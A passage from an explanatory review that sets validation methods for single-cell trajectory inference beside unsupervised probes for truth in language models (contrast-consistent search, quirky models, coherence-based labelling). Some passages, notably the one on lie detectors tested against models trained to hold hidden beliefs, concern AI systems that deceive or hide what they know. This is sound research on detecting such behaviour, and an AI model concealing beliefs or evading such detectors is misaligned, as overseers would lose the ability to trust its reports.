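where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Ten cells in a chain have two tips and a longest path of nine links, so T = 10/10 = 1, the lowest possible value. If nine of the cells instead connect directly to the tenth, there are nine tips and the longest path has two links, so T = 14/3, or about 4.7. To judge whether a tree is unusually straight, the detector compares it with trees built from round Gaussian clouds that have the same number of points and dimensions.

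Given a randomly chosen real dataset and a randomly chosen shuffled copy, the detector scores the real dataset as more trajectory-like 99.7 percent of the time. For the synthetic datasets, the figure is 99.6 percent. Counting the tips of the tree instead gives 88 percent on the real data.

These figures come from an easy task, because shuffling destroys every relationship between genes. The shuffled copies therefore include nothing like a sample of several mature cell types, which has plenty of structure but may have no path between the types. Tenha and Song acknowledge that their test may report a trajectory when the data merely occupy fewer dimensions than the measurements do. *Quantifying the clusterness and trajectoriness of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Lim and Qiu, 2024) addresses the harder distinction by scoring whether data look like separate clusters or a continuous progression, and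 its scores distinguished the two in simulations.

A detector can also miss a real trajectory. A companion paper, *Statistical evidence for the presence of trajectory in single-cell data* (Tenha and Song, 2022), tried three related statistics on cells going through the cell cycle. The data were noisy, and the median p-values were 0.56, 0.34 and 0.16, so none of the statistics gave convincing evidence of a trajectory that was certainly there. A negative result from such a test may mean only that the data are too noisy.

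### Testing genes against an order made from them

Research on a different problem provides some evidence of what trajectory software does with structureless data. Biologists often order cells by their gene activity and then test which genes change along that order. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) call using the same data for both steps "double dipping" in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They found that the tutorials for two popular packages, Seurat and Monocle 3, recommended it.

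The simplest simulation had 500 cells and five genes, with every count drawn from the same distribution, so there were no cell types. A clustering algorithm set to produce two groups then divided the cells, and each gene was tested for a difference between the groups. All five p-values were small.

The algorithm had chosen the groups to be as different as possible, while the test assumed that the groups had nothing to do with the measurements. For a single gene with a Gaussian distribution, splitting 500 cells into a high half and a low half puts the two averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Two random halves would typically differ by only about 0.09 standard deviations. In a standard test, the split would therefore look like overwhelming evidence of two cell types, even though the difference comes only from sorting the cells by that gene. Ordering cells along a path causes the same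 problem, because random variation in a gene affects where each cell is placed.

Neufeld and colleagues also ran Monocle 3 on 500 simulated datasets that were pure noise. It ordered the cells anyway, and the p-values from the tests that followed were too small.

Holding back some of the cells does not help, because a researcher must use their gene activity to place them on the path and then use the same gene activity in the test. Holding back half of the genes avoids this overlap, but each half then produces a different ordering of the cells, so there is no single path against which to test every gene.

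As a remedy, Neufeld and colleagues propose *count splitting*, which divides each count between a training set and a test set. A count is the number of RNA molecules from one gene that the sequencer counted in one cell. Count splitting independently assigns each molecule to the training set with probability ε and to the test set otherwise. The researcher orders the cells using the training set and tests the genes using the test set. Both sets contain every cell and every gene.

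This works if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events that occur at a fixed average rate. Suppose that a count has mean μ. The probability that a molecules go to the training set and b to the test set is the probability of a total of a + b, multiplied by the probability of dividing the total in that way:

P(a, b) = [e^(−μ) μ^(a+b)/(a+b)!] × [(a+b)!/(a! b!)] ε^a (1−ε)^b.

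The factorials of a + b cancel, and the rest separates into

P(a, b) = [e^(−εμ) (εμ)^a/a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)μ) ((1−ε)μ)^b/b!].

The first bracket depends only on a and the second only on b, so the two counts are independent. Each is a Poisson variable with its share of the original mean. A real difference between cells changes μ, so it appears in both sets, while the noise in one set is unrelated to the noise in the other.

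Splitting the counts loses information. With an even split (ε = 0.5), the training counts have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the full counts, and estimates from the test set have about twice the variance. Neufeld and colleagues recommend this split as a compromise but warn that the method works less well when the sequencer has counted few molecules per cell.

The simulation used to measure error rates had 2,700 cells and 2,000 genes, and 90 percent of the genes were unrelated to the path or the cell types. For these unrelated genes, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the correct value of zero 94.9 to 95.0 percent of the time, so the false-positive rate was 5.0 to 5.1 percent, close to the intended 5 percent. For genes with a real effect, the intervals contained the target value 94.9 to 95.6 percent of the time.

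The team then analysed stem cells that were developing into heart muscle. With 10,000 cells from seven time points, count splitting and double dipping mostly identified the same genes, because the real signal was strong. The researchers then kept only the 2,303 cells from day 0, before development had begun, and ordered them with Monocle 3. Double dipping produced false positives among the 2,500 genes tested, while count splitting kept them to the expected rate. Without the date labels, a researcher could have mistaken the double-dipped result for early signs of development.

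Count splitting assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, but gene counts often vary more than that distribution allows. When they do, the two sets it produces are correlated. With an even split, the correlation is about 0.05 when the extra variance is a tenth of the mean, 0.33 when it equals the mean, and 0.83 when it is ten times the mean. In simulations of the last case, count splitting did little better than double dipping. A later version accounts for the extra variance but needs an estimate of its size.

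Even a perfect split protects only against noise. If cells differ mainly in their stage of the cell cycle, that difference will appear in both sets, and genes will correlate with an ordering that a researcher may mistake for development. Neufeld and colleagues removed cell-cycle effects from the stem-cell data for this reason. In the rotation example, count splitting can show that u reflects something real in the data, but not that u is truth.

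Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. If they cluster a language model's activations and then test which dimensions differ between the clusters, some will differ simply because the clustering used those dimensions to separate the data. Testing on new text does not help if its activations also determine its cluster. This form of splitting does not apply directly to activations, because they are not counts. Researchers can instead compare the clusters with a separately recorded property of the text.

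### How smooth arrows can point the wrong way

*RNA velocity* uses a single sample of cells to infer the direction of a path, which similarity alone leaves unknown. When a gene becomes active, the cell first makes unspliced RNA, then cuts out certain segments to produce spliced RNA, which eventually breaks down. Sequencing detects both forms. If u is the amount of unspliced RNA and s the amount of spliced RNA, then

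ds/dt = βu − γs,

where β is the splicing rate and γ is the rate of breakdown. A gene with more unspliced RNA than it needs to replace its losses is becoming more active. Combining the rates of change for many genes gives each cell a direction of travel.

The original software, velocyto, assumes that all genes have the same splicing rate, β, and estimates γ from the relationship between u and s across cells, as *Statistical inference with a manifold-constrained RNA velocity model* (2024) explains. It measures neither rate directly. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.5, and a cell has four units each of unspliced and spliced RNA. The spliced RNA is increasing at a rate of 4 − 2 = 2. If the software overestimates γ as 1.25, the calculated rate is 4 − 5 = −1, and the gene appears to be switching off. This could happen if the sample contains only cells in which the gene is still becoming more active, because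 none of them is in balance and so none shows the correct ratio.

Researchers usually display the result as arrows on a two-dimensional map of the cells, and two steps can make these arrows look more convincing than they should. First, the software reduces noise by averaging each cell's counts with those of similar cells, so neighbouring cells have similar velocities partly because they share data. Second, the software often points each arrow towards an average of the neighbours' positions on the map, giving more weight to neighbours that lie in the direction of the cell's velocity. The arrow can therefore point only towards places where the map has cells. If the map shows a long, narrow band, the arrows will tend to run along it, even when the velocities are mostly noise.

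*RNA velocity unraveled* (Gorin, Fang et al., 2022) used simulations and controlled experiments on real data to study how sensitive the results of this procedure are to researchers' choices, and called for a more rigorous approach. *Pumping the brakes on RNA velocity* (Zheng, Stein-O'Brien et al., 2023) examined how individual steps affect the direction and speed of the estimates. *Quantifying stability via count splitting to guide model selection* (Li, Wei et al., 2026) cites it as showing that arrows on such maps can be misleading.

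Li and colleagues ran five velocity methods on 9,815 mouse cells spanning the development of blood progenitors into red blood cells. Three methods found the correct direction. The other two, scVelo and the standard version of VeloVI, produced arrows from the red blood cells back to the progenitors. Skipping VeloVI's preprocessing step was enough to correct the direction of its arrows.

Despite its error, scVelo scored close to 1 on the usual confidence score, which measures how well each cell's velocity agrees with its neighbours'. Li and colleagues instead used the later version of count splitting to make two copies of the data, ran each method on both, and compared the two velocities for each cell. A score of 1 means the two velocities point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The two methods with reversed arrows had median scores as low as 0.5, while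 the other three scored higher.

The team also compared genes relevant to brain development with irrelevant genes that had similar statistical properties. On 38,262 human brain cells, scVelo's velocities were more reproducible for the irrelevant genes. This kind of null control can reveal a problem that an overall stability score would miss. When the team removed an essential intermediate stage from a set of pancreas cells, all five methods produced arrows and scores similar to those for the full set. The team counts this as robustness, but it also means that the score did not reveal that part of the path was missing.

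Bergen, who led the work on scVelo, and Soldatov, a co-author of the 2018 paper that introduced RNA velocity, published a review of the technique's challenges in 2021, before the critique by Zheng and colleagues. Developers have tried to relax the assumptions behind velocity methods. scVelo estimates a hidden time for each gene in each cell, which lets it fit genes that are not in balance, and VeloVI quantifies the uncertainty of its estimates. The blood-cell results show that these additions do not guarantee the right direction. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks have found no velocity method that is best in all cases, and that high reproducibility is not enough to identify the most accurate one.

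### Controls and independent measurements

Some newer benchmarks include the controls that earlier ones lacked. Open Problems in Single-Cell Analysis, which its organisers described in a 2025 paper, is a community-run collection of benchmarks with both null controls and oracles.

A null control and an oracle together give a score a meaningful scale. In the earlier example of six cells on a fork, a line that missed the fork had a branch F1 score of 0.33. If a null control also scores 0.33 and the oracle scores 1, a researcher can rescale the scores so that 0.33 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. The line then scores 0, and the answer that merged the trunk with one branch drops from 0.71 to about 0.56.

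Controls cannot supply the right answer for real cells, so researchers still need another measurement to find it. *Analytical Methods and Application of Single-Cell and Single-Nucleus Transcriptomics*, a 2026 review of stroke research, cautions that an inferred trajectory does not by itself establish that one kind of cell came from another. *Lineage tracing* can test this. In one version, researchers insert a stretch of DNA into cells and use the gene-editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 to make small changes to it as the cells divide. Each cell passes its changes on to its descendants, so cells that share a rare change probably share an ancestor.

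Crowell and colleagues note that researchers can now read the barcode and the gene activity from the same cell. The barcode is a much stronger check than a second trajectory method because it is separate from the gene activity that determines the path. If a method traces two cell types to a common branch that split late in development, their barcodes should share changes that cells from other branches lack.

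The same barcode change can occur twice by chance. Two living cells that share an ancestor are relatives, so neither shows what the other used to be. Barcodes can therefore confirm a family tree without showing the exact sequence of gene activity along its branches. The simulator TedSim generates barcodes and gene activity together, so developers can test whether a method that uses both recovers a known history.

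Checking RNA velocity requires a measurement of change over time. Li and colleagues suggest a fluorescent indicator that shows where each cell is in the cell cycle. The indicator covers only that process, but its readings don't depend on splicing rates, averaging over neighbours or the layout of a map.

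## Contrast-consistent search: seeking truth through consistency

Nobody has an independent measurement of what a language model represents as true, so contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the logic of negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a method that would still work where human supervision fails, for example when a model learns to produce errors that human raters cannot detect.

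### How the search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions without their answers. For each question, the researcher writes two texts that form a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other tasks use other labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Exactly one text in each pair is right, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each.

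The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This step, called *normalisation*, usually includes some rescaling.

The next step is to train a probe, p(x) = σ(w · h + b), where h is the normalised activation of text x and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Writing x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, training looks for the w and b that minimise the average over all pairs of

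[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a lack of confidence, because one of the two should be near 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.25 because they are not confident. Without the first term, a probe could achieve zero loss by outputting 0 for every text.

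To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first example this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The probe's outputs are a poor guide to how certain the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that the loss is lower for extreme values, however uncertain the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss close to zero.

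The loss also stays the same if true and false are swapped. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, so training can separate the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. No probe can score below 50 percent under this rule, and coin flips on 400 questions would average about 52 percent. The paper also describes a way to identify the groups without labels. If a probe puts two statements in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one. Burns and colleagues did not use this procedure for the accuracies they reported.

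### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all small by today's standards, and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with asking the model directly, after adjusting the threshold so that half of its answers fell on each side. They also trained a probe with the correct labels as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts. It also includes a simpler label-free method, which classifies each pair by the top principal component of the differences between paired activations.

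| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Top principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat direct questioning by four points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. CCS did worst on GPT-J, the only model in the table that, like most current language models, generates text one token at a time from a single stack of layers.

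Several follow-up experiments suggested that what CCS had found was not specific to one dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy when transferred to other datasets. In another test, the team put absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's activations seemed to carry the right answer even when its output was wrong. However, correct answers in the same position had similar effects, so the prefix may have confused the model simply because it was unusual.

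The experiments also relied on labels indirectly. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training set in the original study had equal numbers of each answer, and shows that imbalance can make the method fail. Normalisation is one likely reason. Suppose that truth adds 1 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. If half of the "Yes" texts are true, subtracting their average changes nothing, and the variance along the truth direction is 1. If 90 percent are true, the variance is only 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and if all of them are true, normalisation removes the truth signal completely. A researcher cannot deliberately balance a set of questions that nobody can answer.

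### A perfect score for any property

The argument for CCS depends on truth being unusual in its consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not require anything unusual. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

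p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The averaged answer is [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h, so the probe only indicates whether a question contains a z.

A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes, showing that any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss. The proof uses a slightly corrected version of the confidence term, but a short argument works for the original. The consistency term equals (p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)², so it stays the same when the two outputs are swapped, as does the confidence term. For example, swapping 0.9 and 0.2 changes the answer from yes to no and leaves the loss at 0.05. This works for each question separately, so someone can reverse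 any selection of a probe's answers without changing its loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues add that a real probe may be unable to express them, and that training may not find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only measure position along one direction, and this restriction helps in two ways. After normalisation, the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations have the same average, so no flat boundary can completely separate the two groups. A linear probe therefore cannot get a low loss just by detecting the label. A model also probably has no direction for most arbitrary properties, such as whether a question has an odd number of letters, so a linear probe could not track them on new questions.

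Requiring the probe to be linear does little to restrict the answers it can give on the training questions. Most of the original training sets had 600 questions, which produce 1,200 activations with a single prompt. If each activation has 4,096 dimensions and the only linear relations among the activations are the two that normalisation creates, then for any assignment of answers to the 600 questions that includes both answers, some linear probe reproduces it with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. A low loss on new questions is better evidence, because it shows that the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond the training set. But that pattern could be any of the many properties that the model represents along a direction.

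### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added competing properties to the text to see which one a trained probe picks up. They used three language models, the largest being Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and trained probes from 50 random starting points in each condition. They ran CCS alongside principal component analysis and k-means clustering, with an untrained random probe as a floor and a probe trained with labels as a ceiling.

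In the first experiment, each text contained a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the other half. Both texts in a pair got the same word, which had nothing to do with the review.

On the ordinary reviews, all the label-free methods had high accuracy. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50 percent. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the examples by the added word instead. The CCS runs, which differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, split into two groups, and in a substantial number of runs the probe identified the word with 100 percent accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed a grouping by sentiment, but it was less prominent than the grouping by word.

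A probe using a direction for "Banana" alone would have a high loss, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and the probe would give both the same output. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that CCS could still detect the word if the model has a direction for a combination of features. For example, a direction might have the value 1 for texts ending in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for those ending in "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed". The two texts in each pair would then get opposite outputs, so the loss would be low, but the probe's answer would depend only on the word. Normalisation would not prevent this, because the average value is ½ for both labels. The paper cites evidence that language models do represent combinations of this kind.

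Random words at the end of a review are artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues used an opinion in their second experiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agreed with, then gave her view of the review, which the researchers had assigned at random. The label-free methods again predicted the review's sentiment poorly and Alice's opinion accurately, and this time CCS did so consistently across starting points. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the researchers had to state the opinion about five times to get a similar effect.

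They do not claim that the probe found a representation of Alice's beliefs. It may simply have detected whether two words matched. If Alice says "positive", the text ending in "positive" repeats her word and the other does not, and this difference is enough for a low loss.

In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion about the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, although Alice's pattern was visible in their data too.

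The effect does not always occur. On the topic dataset with random words, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature for Chinchilla, and principal component analysis and k-means still found it. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on newer open models and generally found weaker effects. They could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of the three models they tried. How often CCS goes wrong therefore depends on the model and the text, and a researcher without labels would not know whether it had gone wrong.

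### Contrast pairs do most of the work

Principal component analysis does not use the logic of truth and negation, yet its accuracy in the first table is 70.1 percent, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing this out in 2023. Most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, which cancel out nearly everything the two texts have in common, and much less from the CCS loss.

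The two approaches are also more alike than they look. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. After normalisation both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction along which the pairs differ a lot will therefore also tend to have a low CCS loss, whatever the direction represents.

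Burns and colleagues had reported the same comparison and concluded, more hopefully, that truth is so prominent in these models that even a simple method can find it. That is a reasonable reading of the ten datasets, but the planted words show the weakness of relying on prominence, since the method will find a more prominent feature instead of truth.

CCS and principal component analysis also gave similar answers to individual questions. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated errors, they would agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions. Farquhar and colleagues found more agreement than this kind of calculation predicts in every case they examined, so the two methods tend to make the same errors. A second label-free method therefore adds little confirmation here, as with trajectory methods that all build the same kind of tree.

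### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b with simpler contrast pairs. Each pair was a simple factual sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 at the three layers the paper reports in detail, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

At two of the three layers, the probes had mainly learned to detect negation. One of these probes gave an average output of 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it, although only about half of each group was true. Normalisation should have prevented this, but these probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer. A nonlinear probe can use differences in the spread or shape of the two groups that remain after their averages match. At the third layer, the probe reduced the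 loss in some other way that was also unrelated to truth.

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on six collections of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. These probes scored 81 to 83 percent on a new collection of scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 percent. Training with labels rules out properties that disagree with those labels, but a probe can still learn a property that matches truth only on the kind of sentence it was trained on.

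### Normalising within clusters

If prominent distractors cause the trouble, one remedy is to remove them before the search. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair, group the averages with a clustering algorithm, and normalise each cluster separately.

The banana example shows why this can work. The average of a pair keeps what its two texts share, including the added word, and cancels what differs, including truth, so the clustering should separate bananas from sheds. Within the banana cluster, the troublesome combination is 1 for every positive text and 0 for every negative text. Subtracting the averages within the cluster therefore removes it, just as ordinary normalisation removes the label.

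The results for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, improve greatly in three of the four comparisons with planted distractors. The figures are percent accuracy on the correct answer.

| Planted distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
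| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found that on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, label-free methods did better when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues saw the same pattern on a similar dataset. CCS was 66 percent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 percent accurate when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. Cluster normalisation barely changed either figure. A probe trained with labels scored 81 percent with either prompt. The correct answers were therefore about equally readable in both cases, and the prompt seems to have changed how prominent they were.

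A more serious limit is that clustering can only detect what the two texts in a pair share. A feature such as "most people believe this" changes between a claim and its denial, just as truth does. It therefore cancels in the average, so clustering does not detect it and normalisation does not remove it. This distractor matters most for an alignment monitor. The paper acknowledges that it does not separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of a character the model simulates.

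### Adding more constraints

Burns regards consistency under negation as one constraint among several, and the original paper lists further consistency conditions as possible improvements. Burns has also suggested that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then work out what each one represents. For example, a feature for common belief should give an uncertain answer to a question that no person can answer, while a feature for the model's own conclusions might give a confident one. On this view, the theorem about zero loss is less damaging, because the loss only has to narrow down the candidate features.

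Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few candidates, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding logical rules would not remove these candidates, since a coherent person's beliefs obey the same rules as the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar argument about the axioms of probability, which rule out some properties but leave many besides truth. A useful extra constraint would have to involve something on which truth and belief differ, such as a question that no person can answer. Even then, the researcher has to assume that the model has reached a conclusion and represents it in a form that the probe can read.

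*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts CCS as an eigenvalue problem, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new alignment metrics on it. The second paper treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true, but a low loss cannot justify that interpretation. Burns has since worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on a different approach in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, one of the newer methods that researchers test on deliberately difficult data.

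The 2022 paper did not test CCS on models that lie, because its authors knew of no suitable test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) provides one for lie detectors in general, using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

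### A test that needs no language model

Saelens and colleagues tested their metrics by damaging a correct answer on purpose and checking whether the score fell. Of the tests from cell biology, this one would have exposed the problem with CCS earliest, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, with no trained model or labelled dataset. A probe that answers every question correctly, with an output of 0.95 for the true text and 0.05 for the false one, has a loss of 0.0025. If the two outputs are swapped for a random half of the questions, accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent but the loss is still 0.0025, so the loss cannot identify the correct answers.

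This check shows that the loss permits wrong answers, but not that training will produce them. Testing whether it does requires data with a known competitor, which the planted words and opinions provide. They serve the same purpose as a cell simulator, but the rest of the text and the model's activations are real.

Other checks would have been less reliable. Repeating the banana experiment from different starting points would have raised doubts about CCS, because its probes disagreed with one another. Principal component analysis would have passed the same check, because it settled on the added word. Comparing its answers with those of k-means would have been even more misleading, because both methods had found the word and would have seemed to confirm each other.

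High accuracy on ordinary datasets did not reveal the problem because those datasets had few prominent features besides truth for a probe to find. The answers were balanced, the prompts were tidy, and after normalisation the clearest remaining difference within a pair was often whether the label fitted the question. The transfer results made it less likely that a quirk of one dataset explained the accuracy, but a probe for what people would say also transfers well. If common belief is right about 95 percent of the questions in a dataset, a perfect probe for common belief scores 95 percent, higher than any average in the 2022 results. Accuracy can distinguish two candidate variables only on questions where they give different answers, and Burns and colleagues had not chosen their ten datasets to include such questions.

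## Unsupervised elicitation on data with planted difficulties

Since the original study of CCS, researchers have built test data in which truth differs from the variables that usually match it. Many now describe the goal as *unsupervised elicitation*: getting a model's most accurate answers without labels showing which answers are correct, either by reading its activations or by changing its outputs.

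### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted the disagreement in the models themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. On Bob's addition problems, for example, the model accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. On Bob's questions about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, it answers according to whether the city lies east of Greenwich. The researchers therefore know both the right answer and the error the model has learned. To check that the right answer could still be found on Bob's prompts, they trained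 a probe on those prompts with correct labels, and it did almost as well as one trained on Alice's.

The main test was to train probes on Alice's easy questions and apply them to Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. The two can differ on Bob's questions, so the probe's results there show which one it learned.

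They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers averaged 0.53, which served as the floor, and a probe trained on Alice's correct answers averaged 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

(AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor),

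so an AUROC of 0.70 would recover 0.17/0.34, or half.

| Method | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 72% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
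| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 60% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The bottom rows are the most damaging to label-free search, whose main appeal is that it can train on questions nobody can label. CCS did far worse when it trained on all the questions than when it trained only on easy ones. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and principal component analysis gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. The one advantage they found is that these probes rarely switch to tracking Bob's answers. Logistic regression often does so in the later layers, so its layer has to be chosen carefully.

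CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers phrased the questions for one model, Mistral 7B, in many ways instead of one, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67 percent to just below zero. The share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

The planted errors did not always work. On questions about who wrote a book, the floor and the ceiling were both about 0.64, and CCS recovered −1,459 percent of the gap. Dividing by a gap that is almost zero makes the score meaningless, so the team averaged the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the overall shares.

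They also tried a detector that learns what probe outputs look like across all the layers on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without trying to find the right answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over datasets. The detector might have been responding only to the name, but it did worse on datasets where Alice's and Bob's answers differed little, which suggests that the name wasn't the only factor.

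A quirky model's errors follow a simple rule that a single word, "Bob", switches on. A model that hides what it knows for some other reason might represent the truth quite differently, and good results on quirky models don't rule that out.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in activation space. It starts with a pretrained model and a pile of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. If D is a set of claims with labels, its score is

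U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D), where P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims).

P is *mutual predictability*. The algorithm hides the label yᵢ of one claim xᵢ, shows the model all the other labeled claims as examples, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the log probabilities. P is high when the labels seem to follow one concept the model has learned. But giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked true.

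The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers started with α = 50. At that setting, raising one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 50 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about 2.7, to the score. Removing one contradiction adds at most 2, even if the sum counts the pair in both orders. This may be why maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and why the algorithm also repairs them directly.

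No computer could check every possible set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it whichever label the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
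4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually drops.

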